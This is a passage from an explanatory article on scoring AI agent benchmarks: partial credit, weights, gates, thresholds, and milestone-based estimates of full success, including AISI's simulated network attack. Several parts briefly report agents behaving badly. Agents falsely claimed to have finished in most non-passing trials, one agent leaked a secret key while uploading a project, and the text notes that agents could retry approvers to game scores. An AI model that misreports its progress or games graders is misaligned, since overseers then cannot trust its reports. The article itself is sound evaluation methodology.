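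Ma and colleagues go further and run a task's checks after every turn in which the agent uses tools. They do this to train agents, not to compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which was best. In their example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off the others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, while another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off one of the two others. Both fail, but rerunning the checks after each turn shows that the second made more progress.

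Interim checks must not alter the environment, because the agent will go on working in it. In Chen's case, the τ-bench grader left the reference solution's records in the database, which would be much more damaging in the middle of a trial. The agent must also not see the results, or it could try one approver after another until its score went up. Fu and colleagues deliberately give written feedback with each checkpoint because they want to measure whether agents learn from earlier tasks, rather than how well an agent works unaided.

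### Credit that an agent can lose

If the grader reads the state more than once, its author has to decide what happens when the agent undoes its own work. AgentBoard's progress rate keeps the highest level reached so far. Ma and colleagues use the current level. They define progress in state *s* as the share of the *K* checks that pass,

Φ(*s*) = (1/*K*) Σ *C*ₘ(*s*)

where *C*ₘ(*s*) is 1 if check *m* passes and 0 otherwise. The reward for turn *t* is the change in progress multiplied by a constant *c*, which they set to 0.5:

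*r*ₜ = *c*(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

For an agent that prepares the expense claim and then deletes it, the rewards would be as follows.

| Turn | Progress afterwards | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creates a claim | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Attaches the three valid receipts | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Enters the amounts | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Looks up the approver's name | 0.6 | 0 |
| Selects the approver | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Deletes the claim | 0 | −0.4 |

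The rewards add up to the difference between final and initial progress, which is 0 here, because the intermediate terms cancel. Looking up the name earns nothing because it changes no record, even though the agent needed to do it. Under a rule that keeps the maximum, the same run would score 0.8.

The better rule depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The agent showed that it can select receipts, but the later deletion left the accounts department without an expense claim. In training, Ma and colleagues got better results by crediting each turn separately. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on AppWorld, completed 71.5% of the tasks in the standard test set with this method, compared with 65.4% when they added only the final progress to the reward for the whole attempt.

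Ma and colleagues also count only the checks that fail before the agent acts, so progress starts at 0. All five expense checks meet this condition. A sixth check, "no other record has changed", would not, because it passes at the start. If it were included and all six checks had equal weight, an agent that did nothing would score 0.17.

Leaving out such checks removes this free credit, but the progress measure then can't detect damage. An agent that filed a perfect claim and also overwrote the employee's bank details would still have a progress of 1. The reward in *ProCredit* therefore needs its second component, the environment's ordinary pass-or-fail verdict, which can still reject the run. *VibeLifeBench* can't leave such checks out, because it treats staying silent when nothing needs attention as correct behaviour. An idle agent is always silent, so a benchmark of this sort has a floor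 above 0, and its scores are easier to interpret if the evaluators publish that floor.

### What the weights express

Giving checkpoints equal weights is itself a judgment that they matter equally. For the expense claim, an author might instead assign 0.1 to the claim existing, 0.3 to the receipts, 0.3 to the total, 0.1 to the approver and 0.2 to submission. The complete claim that the agent never submitted still scores 0.8. The empty claim falls from 0.6 to 0.4 because more of the weight is now on the receipts and the total, which require some understanding of the receipts.

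The new weights have a drawback. A correct claim sent to the wrong approver now scores 0.9, up from 0.8, although it may sit in the wrong person's inbox for weeks. Choosing an approver takes little effort, but a wrong choice can make the rest of the work useless. Authors need to decide whether their weights represent difficulty, which would give this step a low weight, or value to the user, which would give it a high one.

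Li and colleagues weight checks partly to reward work that generalises. In the repair tasks they describe, the agent can see public checks that cover command-line behaviour, file formats and a few simple examples, but these carry relatively little weight. Most of the credit depends on hidden checks with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images, so a program that handles only the visible examples can't score highly.

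*VibeLifeBench* weights each check by how serious a failure would be. Checks for leaking personal information or exceeding a fixed budget carry far more weight than checks for cosmetic oversights. The cross-stage and final tiers contain 19.1% of the checks and 26.8% of the weight, so their checks count on average about one and a half times as much as per-stage checks. Because the score is a weighted sum, an agent that passed every per-stage check and failed all the others would still earn about 73% of the total weight. It therefore seems too strong to say, as the developers do, that the weighting stops an agent from hiding an unsafe action behind many routine successes.

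TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company (Xu and colleagues, 2024), reserves a large bonus for finishing. Half of the score is the share of checkpoint credit earned, and the other half depends on passing all of them:

*S* = ½ × (share of checkpoint credit) + ½ × [all checkpoints pass]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With five equal expense checks, the complete but unsubmitted claim gets 0.4, the empty claim gets 0.3, and only a perfect claim gets more than 0.5. Unfinished work therefore scores far below finished work, however many small steps it contains. The reward in *ProCredit* is similar, with 1.5 for a successful attempt and at most 0.5 for a failed one. The drawback is a large jump in the score when the last check passes. With 50 checks, failing just one lowers the score by 51%.

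Another weighting decision arises when an evaluation combines several tasks. Fu and colleagues give the agent between two and six tasks in each simulated scenario. They calculate the share of checkpoints passed for each task and average these shares:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ (checkpoints passed in task *i* / checkpoints in task *i*)

Suppose an agent passes both checkpoints in a short task and two of the eight in a long one. Averaging the share of checkpoints passed in each task gives (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625, while pooling all ten checkpoints gives 4/10, or 0.4. Averaging stops tasks with many checkpoints from dominating the result, but each checkpoint in the short task then counts four times as much as one in the long task.

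Adding up checkpoint scores makes most sense when each checkpoint has value on its own. For example, an employee who completes three of five separate assignments has done something useful. But the parts of a single expense claim are worth little until all of them are complete, and a simple sum can't reflect that with any choice of positive weights.

### Gates that cancel credit

A hard gate is a requirement that cancels all credit if the agent fails it. The grader multiplies the partial score by the gate:

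*R*(gated) = *G* × *R*

Here *G* is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. Agent-Diff's pass-or-fail verdict used the same multiplication. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, a task that migrates an old application to a new software version has "hard-fail compatibility gates", and a statistics task has an "honesty gate" with an audit for leaked data.

The obvious gate for the expense claim is the right set of receipts. The table below shows the result of applying this gate to the unequal weights, alongside the results of the other rules.

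| Trial | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Half for completion | Unequal weights with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and submitted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, never submitted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct, sent to the wrong approver | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Includes the duplicate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Empty, submitted to the right approver | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

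The gate correctly gives the empty claim a score of 0. But it gives the claim with the duplicate the same score, even though that claim contains all the valid receipts. If the author also gated the approver and the submission, every incomplete claim in the table would score 0, and the partial score would become a binary criterion again. Each gate makes the score less detailed, but guarantees that any claim with a positive score has passed that gate's check.

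A less drastic option is to count the approver and status checks only if the claim contains at least one valid receipt. With equal weights, the empty claim would then score 0.2 for existing, and the one with the duplicate would still score 0.6.

Gates also make grading errors more serious. If a check with a weight of 0.2 wrongly rejects a receipt because of its file name, a perfect trial scores 0.8 when the check is ordinary and 0 when it is a gate. Gates are best reserved for requirements that a program can verify with near certainty and that, if broken, make the rest of the work worthless or harmful.

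Harmful side effects can be reported separately from the score. *OSWorld 2.0* does this for a subset of its tasks, checking for exposed passwords and keys, damaged documents, full disks and weakened security settings. In one trial, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site as instructed but published a secret key along with it. Separate reporting lets readers see both how much of the task the agent completed and what harm it did, but anyone who looks only at the ranking will miss the harm.

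### Turning a partial score into a pass

Many benchmarks with checkpoints also publish a pass rate, which requires a threshold. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a trial as complete only if its partial score is 1.00. Li and colleagues use a lower threshold of 0.95 for their main results. For the best model they tested, this raised the number of completed tasks from 9 to 13 out of 46.

A threshold below 1 is understandable when a task includes continuous checks, since a reproduced measurement may never match the reference closely enough to earn full credit. For binary checks, the effect depends on how many there are. A threshold of 0.95 requires the agent to pass every check in a task with five equal checks, but in a task with 25 it can miss any one and still pass with 0.96, even if it never submits the claim. An author who wants a lenient threshold can prevent this by making submission a gate.

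Work that is nearly right can still fail under a strict threshold, as the conference trip task in *OSWorld 2.0* shows. The agent entered five expense lines, attached three supporting documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim. It lost credit for small discrepancies in the location used for the daily allowance and for a few images missing from the attachments. Its score of 0.76 counted as a failure on the benchmark's binary measure.

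## What partial scores show that pass rates do not

On two demanding benchmarks from mid-2026, the best agents earned just over half of the available credit but completed 21% and 28% of the tasks. Much of the credit therefore came from trials that count as failures in the pass rate. This partial credit can reveal differences between agents that are not visible in the pass rate, but its meaning depends on the checkpoints and on how much time the agents had.

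### What lies behind a zero

For *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on each of the 46 tasks, for a total of 782 trials. Each trial had a 90-minute limit and a pass threshold of 0.95.

| Partial score | Trials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 or more (pass) | 50 | 6.4% |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

A pass rate combines the last two rows, even though the middle row covers a wide range of work. Ninety trials scored between 0.75 and 0.95, so near-misses were almost twice as common as passes. With a threshold of 1, ten of the 17 models completed no tasks, so the pass rate can't rank them against each other.

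Partial scores break such ties, though some of the differences are too small to trust. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 completed any tasks, even at 0.95. Kimi K2.6 had a mean score of 0.25 and came within 0.01 of a pass in its best trial, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. Four other models completed one task each, with means from 0.27 to 0.32. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, which is plausible when they spread over most of the range. The standard error of a mean over 46 tasks would be 0.3/√46, or 0.044, and the standard error of the difference between two such means would be about 0.06. The gap of 0.15 between Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 is probably real, but the gap of 0.05 between the highest and lowest of the other four models could easily be chance.

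The scores also help explain the failures. In 79% of the unresolved trials, the agent was still working when time ran out. Most of these agents were far from finished, with mean scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. The 79% figure is approximate because the analysis covers 660 unresolved trials, while 782 trials minus 50 passes leaves 732.

In 14 other trials, the agent chose to stop with time left and a score of at least 0.75. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents overestimating how much they have done. That is probably part of the explanation, but half of these trials were on a single legal task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. Pass-or-fail results would have shown seven failures, but not that the scores were so similar. When so many agents stop at about the same point, evaluators should also check whether the instruction mentions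 what is required by the checks the agents failed.

### More credit with fewer completed tasks

Li and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.74 between pass rate and mean partial score. This statistic is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Given how many tasks each model completed at the 0.95 threshold, ties alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.98, so some models must have earned higher mean partial scores than others while completing fewer tasks.

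For example, the table gives results for the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, with a limit of 500 steps. The top three models in the table could make several tool calls in one step.

| Model | Tasks completed | Mean partial score | Mean score on uncompleted tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
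| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

The last column follows from the other two. A completed task always scores 1 on this benchmark, so if *C* is the completion rate and *S* the mean partial score, the mean score on uncompleted tasks is

*m* = (*S* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 but matched it on partial score because it got further on the tasks it failed. With 108 tasks, each completion rate has a standard error of more than three points, so this reversal is suggestive at most. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on the tasks it didn't complete (last column). Its mean partial score is higher, at 54.8%, because it includes the completed tasks.

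Completion falls steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. Partial scores also seem to fall with length, but they remain above zero, so they give some information about tasks that no model completes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stay high on the longest workflows, which seems too generous given another of its analyses. Across five models, the average partial score was below 0.3 on 76.3% of tasks that take a person more than two hours, compared with 44.4% of tasks that take less than half an hour. Those averages include weaker models, so the best models' scores may fall less.

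### Many checks, few completions

Part of the gap between the two measures is arithmetic. A task in *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checks, and the agent has to pass all of them. If it passes each with a probability of 97%, and the results are independent, it completes the task with a probability of

0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44

An agent that gets 97% of the details right would thus fail more than half of its tasks. Independence here means that the result of one check gives no information about the others.

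This calculation shows why strict completion is hard, but it doesn't describe how agents actually fail. If Claude Opus 4.8 passed each check independently with a probability of 0.548, it would complete a task with a probability of 0.548²⁷, or about one in 11 million. It actually completed 20.6% of tasks. If checks were independent, that rate would require a probability of about 94% per check, and the mean partial score would then also be about 94%, not 54.8%.

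If the checks were independent, nearly every trial would also get a middling score. With 27 equally weighted checks and a 0.548 probability of passing each one, the standard deviation of the score is less than 0.10, so hardly any trial would score below 0.3 or above 0.8. Real results are much more spread out. When the developers examined one run per task, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on 31% and MiniMax M3 on 45%.

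An invented mixture fits better. Suppose an agent passes every check on 20% of tasks, none on another 20%, and 58% of the checks on the remaining 60%. Its mean partial score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.548

and its completion rate is 20%, close to the real figures for Claude Opus 4.8. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, so the two averages can't reveal which one is right.

Checks pass and fail together for at least two reasons. Tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent that passes one check on an easy task will probably pass the rest. One mistake can also affect several checks within a trial, as the duplicate taxi receipt does in the expense claim. In one purchasing task in *OSWorld 2.0*, new messages change the budget and the choice of vendor while the agent is working. An agent that misses a message may make several purchases under the old rules. Twenty failed checks may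 therefore result from one misunderstanding, and fixing it could raise the score much more than fixing one of twenty unrelated slips.

### Steps completed before anyone finished

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 trials. It was the first model to do so, so every earlier model had a completion rate of zero.

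The number of steps completed differed even among models that never finished the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps, while older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early. Counting only completed attacks would have shown no change from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, and then a sudden jump.

The scored unit is the step, although McFadyen and colleagues, who reuse AISI's data, refer in one place to 32 milestones and in another to 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. Their chart plots the proportion of the 32 steps completed, so an agent that completes 16 steps scores 0.5, regardless of how many milestones that includes. AISI plots the average number of steps completed and shows the milestones only as reference lines. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a later AISI chart in which the 32nd step coincides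 with the ninth milestone.

Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Claude Opus 4.6. Its three complete trials account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18. Most of the improvement therefore came from the complete trials, and the unfinished ones got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average. With ten trials, this pattern may be partly luck. A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 trials (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

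Step counts also depend on the test conditions. AISI notes that the simulated network has no active defenders and that the test doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. A model that completes 22 steps there might not get as far against a well-defended company.

### Progress depends on the budget

An unfinished trial may show what the agent can't do, or it may only show when the evaluators stopped it. In AISI's tests, models went on completing steps as the budget rose, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on the same range and estimated how quickly each was still improving at its limit. If *y* is the mean score as a percentage and *B* the largest budget, the rate is

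*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase in budget. A curve counted as flat if *g* was below 1. Three of the five models were still improving. The two with flat curves were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently got stuck early, and the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high average.

The test is so sensitive on this range that "still improving" can mean a single extra step. With five trials of 32 steps each, one extra step in one trial raises the mean by 0.6 points and gives a *g* of about 2. The result shows that a score at 100 million tokens isn't necessarily a ceiling, but it gives little idea of how much a larger budget would add.

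Raising the token budget helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by 11.7 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

Time limits have a similar effect. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected defects in the 46 original tasks, added 31 more, and gave 15 models three hours per task. The grader ran every 30 minutes. The mean score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, and 42% of the passes came after the first hour. Results from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, time limit and models all changed.

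A shorter time limit would also have changed the ranking. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 came fourth after three hours but would have come ninth after one. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its steps took 141 seconds on average, compared with 23 for MiniMax M3. A score under a time limit therefore partly measures how quickly a model responds, which matters to someone waiting for the result but is separate from whether the model can do the work.

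Scores can also fall with more time. In 65 trials, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score after 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where an agent can spoil a good position. The curves for the simulated attack are cumulative, so they can't show such losses.

It is harder to tell whether extra computation mostly raises partial scores or completion rates. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that it mostly raises partial scores, but the paper's main comparison suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was about 10% higher, while its completion rate was more than 50% higher. However, comparing two different models can't isolate the effect of tokens. Evaluators would have to run the same model at several token budgets and report both measures for each.

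### Interpreting a score of 55%

If only a score of 1 counts as complete, an agent's completion rate can't exceed its mean partial score, but it can be much lower. An agent with a mean partial score of 55% has a completion rate of 55% if it completes 55% of tasks and does nothing on the others, but a completion rate of 0 if it does 55% of every task. Its completion rate can be anywhere in that range, so the mean partial score can't be read as its chance of success.

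A score of 55% also doesn't mean that the agent has done 55% of the work. Creating an empty expense claim takes one click, while noticing the duplicate receipt requires comparing documents, but each may count as one checkpoint. Similarly, in the 32-step simulated attack, going from 16 steps to 22 may be much harder or much easier than going from 0 to 6. Step counts show which of two trials got further along the same route, but they don't measure how much more work that took.

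The choice of checkpoints can also make the gap between partial credit and completion look larger. In 30 of the tasks that Li and colleagues added for the second version, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and must write one that behaves the same way on hidden cases. The average score was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit on a six-stage ladder. The difference shows that agents earned partial credit, but if the lower stages are easy, the gap will be large even when the agents are nowhere near a working program.

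Weights can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent submits an empty claim to the right approver. Another prepares a claim with the right receipts and total, but picks the wrong approver and never submits it. The weights below apply, in order, to the claim's existence, receipts, total, approver and status.

| Weights | Empty claim, submitted | Right contents, wrong approver, not submitted |
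| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All the rows are defensible, but they lead to different results. Under a strict pass-or-fail criterion, both agents fail whatever the weights, as long as every weight is above zero.

The mix of tasks also acts as a set of weights. In the second version of the terminal benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has a mean score of 0.69 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 0.67. GPT-6 Astra leads by 0.93 to 0.84 on the 30 tasks that involve reproducing a program, but trails by 0.54 to 0.57 on the other 47. If program-reproduction tasks made up less than about a quarter of the benchmark instead of 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher mean.

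Evaluators can make comparisons of partial scores less arbitrary by publishing the pass rate for each checkpoint. If one agent does at least as well as another on every checkpoint, it will score at least as high under any weights. If it does better on some and worse on others, readers can apply weights that suit their purpose.

The value of unfinished work depends on who receives it. An unsubmitted expense claim is worthless unless someone looks at it before the deadline. A colleague who takes over a claim with a wrong total must first find the mistake, which may take as long as preparing the claim again. During an evaluation, the grader identifies the failed check, but in ordinary use there may be no grader. The agent's own account is unreliable. Li and colleagues found that 92% of agents' reports that they had finished came from trials that never passed. Their harness inflates that share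 because it sends the agent back to work after each false report, and some agents made dozens in one trial. Even so, someone who receives work that is 55% complete will often have to check all of it.

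## Estimating the chance of full success from milestones

An average partial score can't be converted into the probability that an agent will finish a task, and measuring that probability directly takes many trials when the task is hard. An agent that succeeds in one trial in 1,000 needs 1,000 trials on average to succeed once. A usable estimate takes many more, because with *s* observed successes the relative standard error is about 1/√*s*. Observing ten successes would take about 10,000 trials, or 15,000 hours of agent time at 90 minutes per trial, and the relative standard error would still be roughly 30%.

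Evaluators usually run far fewer trials, and a small sample can miss even a moderate success rate. As *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) notes in its tests of small coding agents, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs. If the task is to carry out a cyberattack, a success rate well below 10% may still be unacceptable.

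### Multiplying the success rates of the stages

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in 2024, the milestone method, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe and test. The evaluators divide the task into a sequence of *n* milestones and run a batch of trials on the first stage. They start a second batch from a state in which the first milestone is already complete, measure how often the agent reaches the second, and continue in this way to the end. The estimate is the product of these rates:

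P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the agent reaches the second milestone, given that it has reached the first. For the expense claim, the stages could be attaching the right receipts, completing the form and submitting it. If the agent succeeds in 40%, 50% and 90% of its attempts at these stages, the estimate for the whole task is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 18%.

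Each factor is larger than the product, so estimating each factor takes fewer trials than estimating the product directly. Statisticians use the same idea in multilevel splitting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that this method expresses a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

Separate batches also show how an agent performs at late stages it seldom reaches on its own. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had never reached the earlier state in most of the failures that at first made it seem poor at reusing that state.

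### The variance in a two-stage task

Suppose a task has two stages, and the agent passes each in 5% of trials. Its true success rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. With 100 full trials, the variance of the measured rate is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N* = 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100 ≈ 2.49 × 10⁻⁵

The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, twice the rate itself. All 100 trials would fail 78% of the time.

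With 100 trials per stage instead, each stage's estimate has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 100 = 0.000475. For two independent estimates with means *a* and *b* and variances *v* and *w*, the variance of the product is

*a*²*w* + *b*²*v* + *vw* = 2 × 0.0025 × 0.000475 + 0.000475² ≈ 2.60 × 10⁻⁶

This variance is about 9.6 times lower than for full trials, and the standard error falls to 0.16 points. Højmark and colleagues' printed formula omits the last term, *vw*, and would give a factor of 10.5. Their general result, that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance, still holds with the term included.

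Both methods use equal resources if each stage is half of the task and every full trial runs to the end. If the evaluators can stop a full trial when it fails the first stage, they can run about 190 of them with the same resources, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 5. The calculation also treats the 100 second-stage trials as independent. They won't be if they start from the agent's own work, because only about five of the 100 first-stage trials will pass, and the second-stage trials will have to share those starting points.

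### A test on ten tasks

A low-variance estimate is useful only if it is close to the true rate. Højmark and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to compare the product of the milestone success rates with the success rate in full trials. They tested ten tasks, including debugging a script, calculating figures from a data file, and following a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. For each task they ran 100 full trials and 100 trials per milestone. The agent had to submit intermediate answers at set points. Each trial of a later milestone continued the transcript of a randomly chosen trial that had passed the previous milestone, and the agent could use only the messages remaining in that trial's limit.

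They graded the full trials by a strict rule, which required every intermediate answer, in order, as well as the final one, and by a lenient rule, which required only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Product estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Full trials, strict rule | Full trials, final answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modify and run a program | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
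| Debug a script | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
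| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The estimates fit well under the strict rule, and only the first task fell outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten success rates were above the upper limit. The marathon and Collatz rates exceeded it by less than one standard error, which could be due to chance. The scavenger hunt and freon rates exceeded it by 31 and 26 points, which is too much to be due to chance.

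Both rules graded the same trials, so the last two columns differ by the share of trials that reached the right answer without submitting every milestone correctly and in order. That share was a third in the scavenger hunt and the freon task. Some agents forgot to submit an intermediate answer or used the wrong format. Others solved the task in a different way. One set of milestones assumed speeds in kilometres per hour, for example, but the model used marathons per hour. In another task, an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess the next answer from 12 options.

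The direction of the error follows from what the product measures:

P(success) = P(success through the milestones) + P(success by another route)

The method estimates only the first term, and the second can't be negative. An agent that files the expense claim with a single script may never create the half-finished draft that the first milestone checks for. The models in this test date from 2024, but the argument doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. The test probably favoured the method, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

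### Where each stage starts

Missing routes always lower the estimate, but the starting states can raise or lower it. Evaluators can start a stage from a solution a person wrote, as the Google DeepMind researchers did, or from the agent's own successful trials. A person's work may be tidier than the agent's and make the next stage easier, or it may follow an approach the agent finds hard to continue.

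The first task in the table shows how much this choice matters. Only seven of 100 trials passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and the agent then almost never passed the second. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which implies that the agent passed that stage more than half the time. It is less clear which estimate was closer to the truth, because the strict success rate of 1% rests on a single success. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 trials about a quarter of the time.

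Newer models' success also depends on the work they inherit. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-6-Sol, programming tasks that another model had wrongly declared finished. On one of its two benchmarks, the inherited code already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests in the median case. Success rates there were still 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when the same models started the same tasks from scratch, and most failed attempts ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The inherited code had failed the task's tests, whereas work at a milestone has passed a check, so the finding applies to milestones only where the check misses defects. That is likely if the check covers only a few properties of the work.

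Starting from prepared states can also remove a correlation between stages. Suppose an agent finds a good plan in 5% of trials and then passes both stages, but otherwise passes neither. A trial that starts afresh at either stage will succeed 5% of the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, although the true rate of full success is 5%. If the second stage instead continues the transcript of a successful first stage, the agent keeps its plan and always passes, so the product is the correct 5%.

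### When every trial of a stage fails

If every trial fails at one stage, the product is zero, which is rarely believable. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore reported an upper limit on the chance of full success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of the DeepMind results, for a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided trials at every milestone, and the reported upper limit was below one in 2,700.

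Forty failures in forty full trials would show only that the success rate is below about 9%. The much lower limit from the milestones depends on assuming that the agent has to pass all four, and that its chance of passing each is no better in a real attempt than from the prepared state. Neither assumption can be tested with the forty failures.

The limit also applies to one trial, and somebody with a harmful aim could make many. The risk then depends on what a failure costs. Let *p* be a small probability of passing each of *k* milestones, and *B* a large number of attempts at individual milestones. As long as full success remains unlikely, its probability is approximately

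*Bp*ᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(*Bp*)ᵏ / *k*! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of full success stays at or below 1%. Their formula gives 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the number is 10. An evaluator who reports an upper limit therefore needs to state whether an attacker could save intermediate results, such as a stolen password.

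The Google DeepMind researchers had another fallback for stages that the agent couldn't pass. The model proposes several next steps, ranked by the probability it assigns to them, and a human expert picks the first that looks useful. Picking the *i*-th proposal multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so even the top proposal halves it. A 20-step trial in which the expert always picked the top proposal would get an estimate of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that this method severely underestimated the success rate on all their tasks. For the freon task, it gave 0.2%, while 91% of full trials reached the right answer.

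### What a long task adds to its stages

The same product can serve as a baseline for a different question. Long tasks have more steps at which to fail, and Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to check whether anything else makes them harder. They let *q*ᵢ be the agent's success rate at stage *i* from a prepared checkpoint, and define

P(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

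Evaluators fix the stages, starting states and budgets in advance, then measure P(observed) in full trials with the same agent. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = log(P(expected) / P(observed))

In their example, an agent has to make four independent repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time. The expected rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent does so in only 10% of trials, Γ is log(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on the individual repairs. A negative Γ means it succeeds more often than expected. For the scavenger hunt, Γ is log(0.392/0.79), or −0.70.

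The residual can be divided among the stages. If *r*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i* in full trials that passed all the earlier stages, then

Γ = Σ log(*q*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

The largest term shows the stage where the shortfall appears, though the cause may lie earlier. An agent that names a database column carelessly in the first repair may not fail until the third. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend follow-up experiments that change one thing at a time, such as clearing the agent's message history or correcting the files it left behind.

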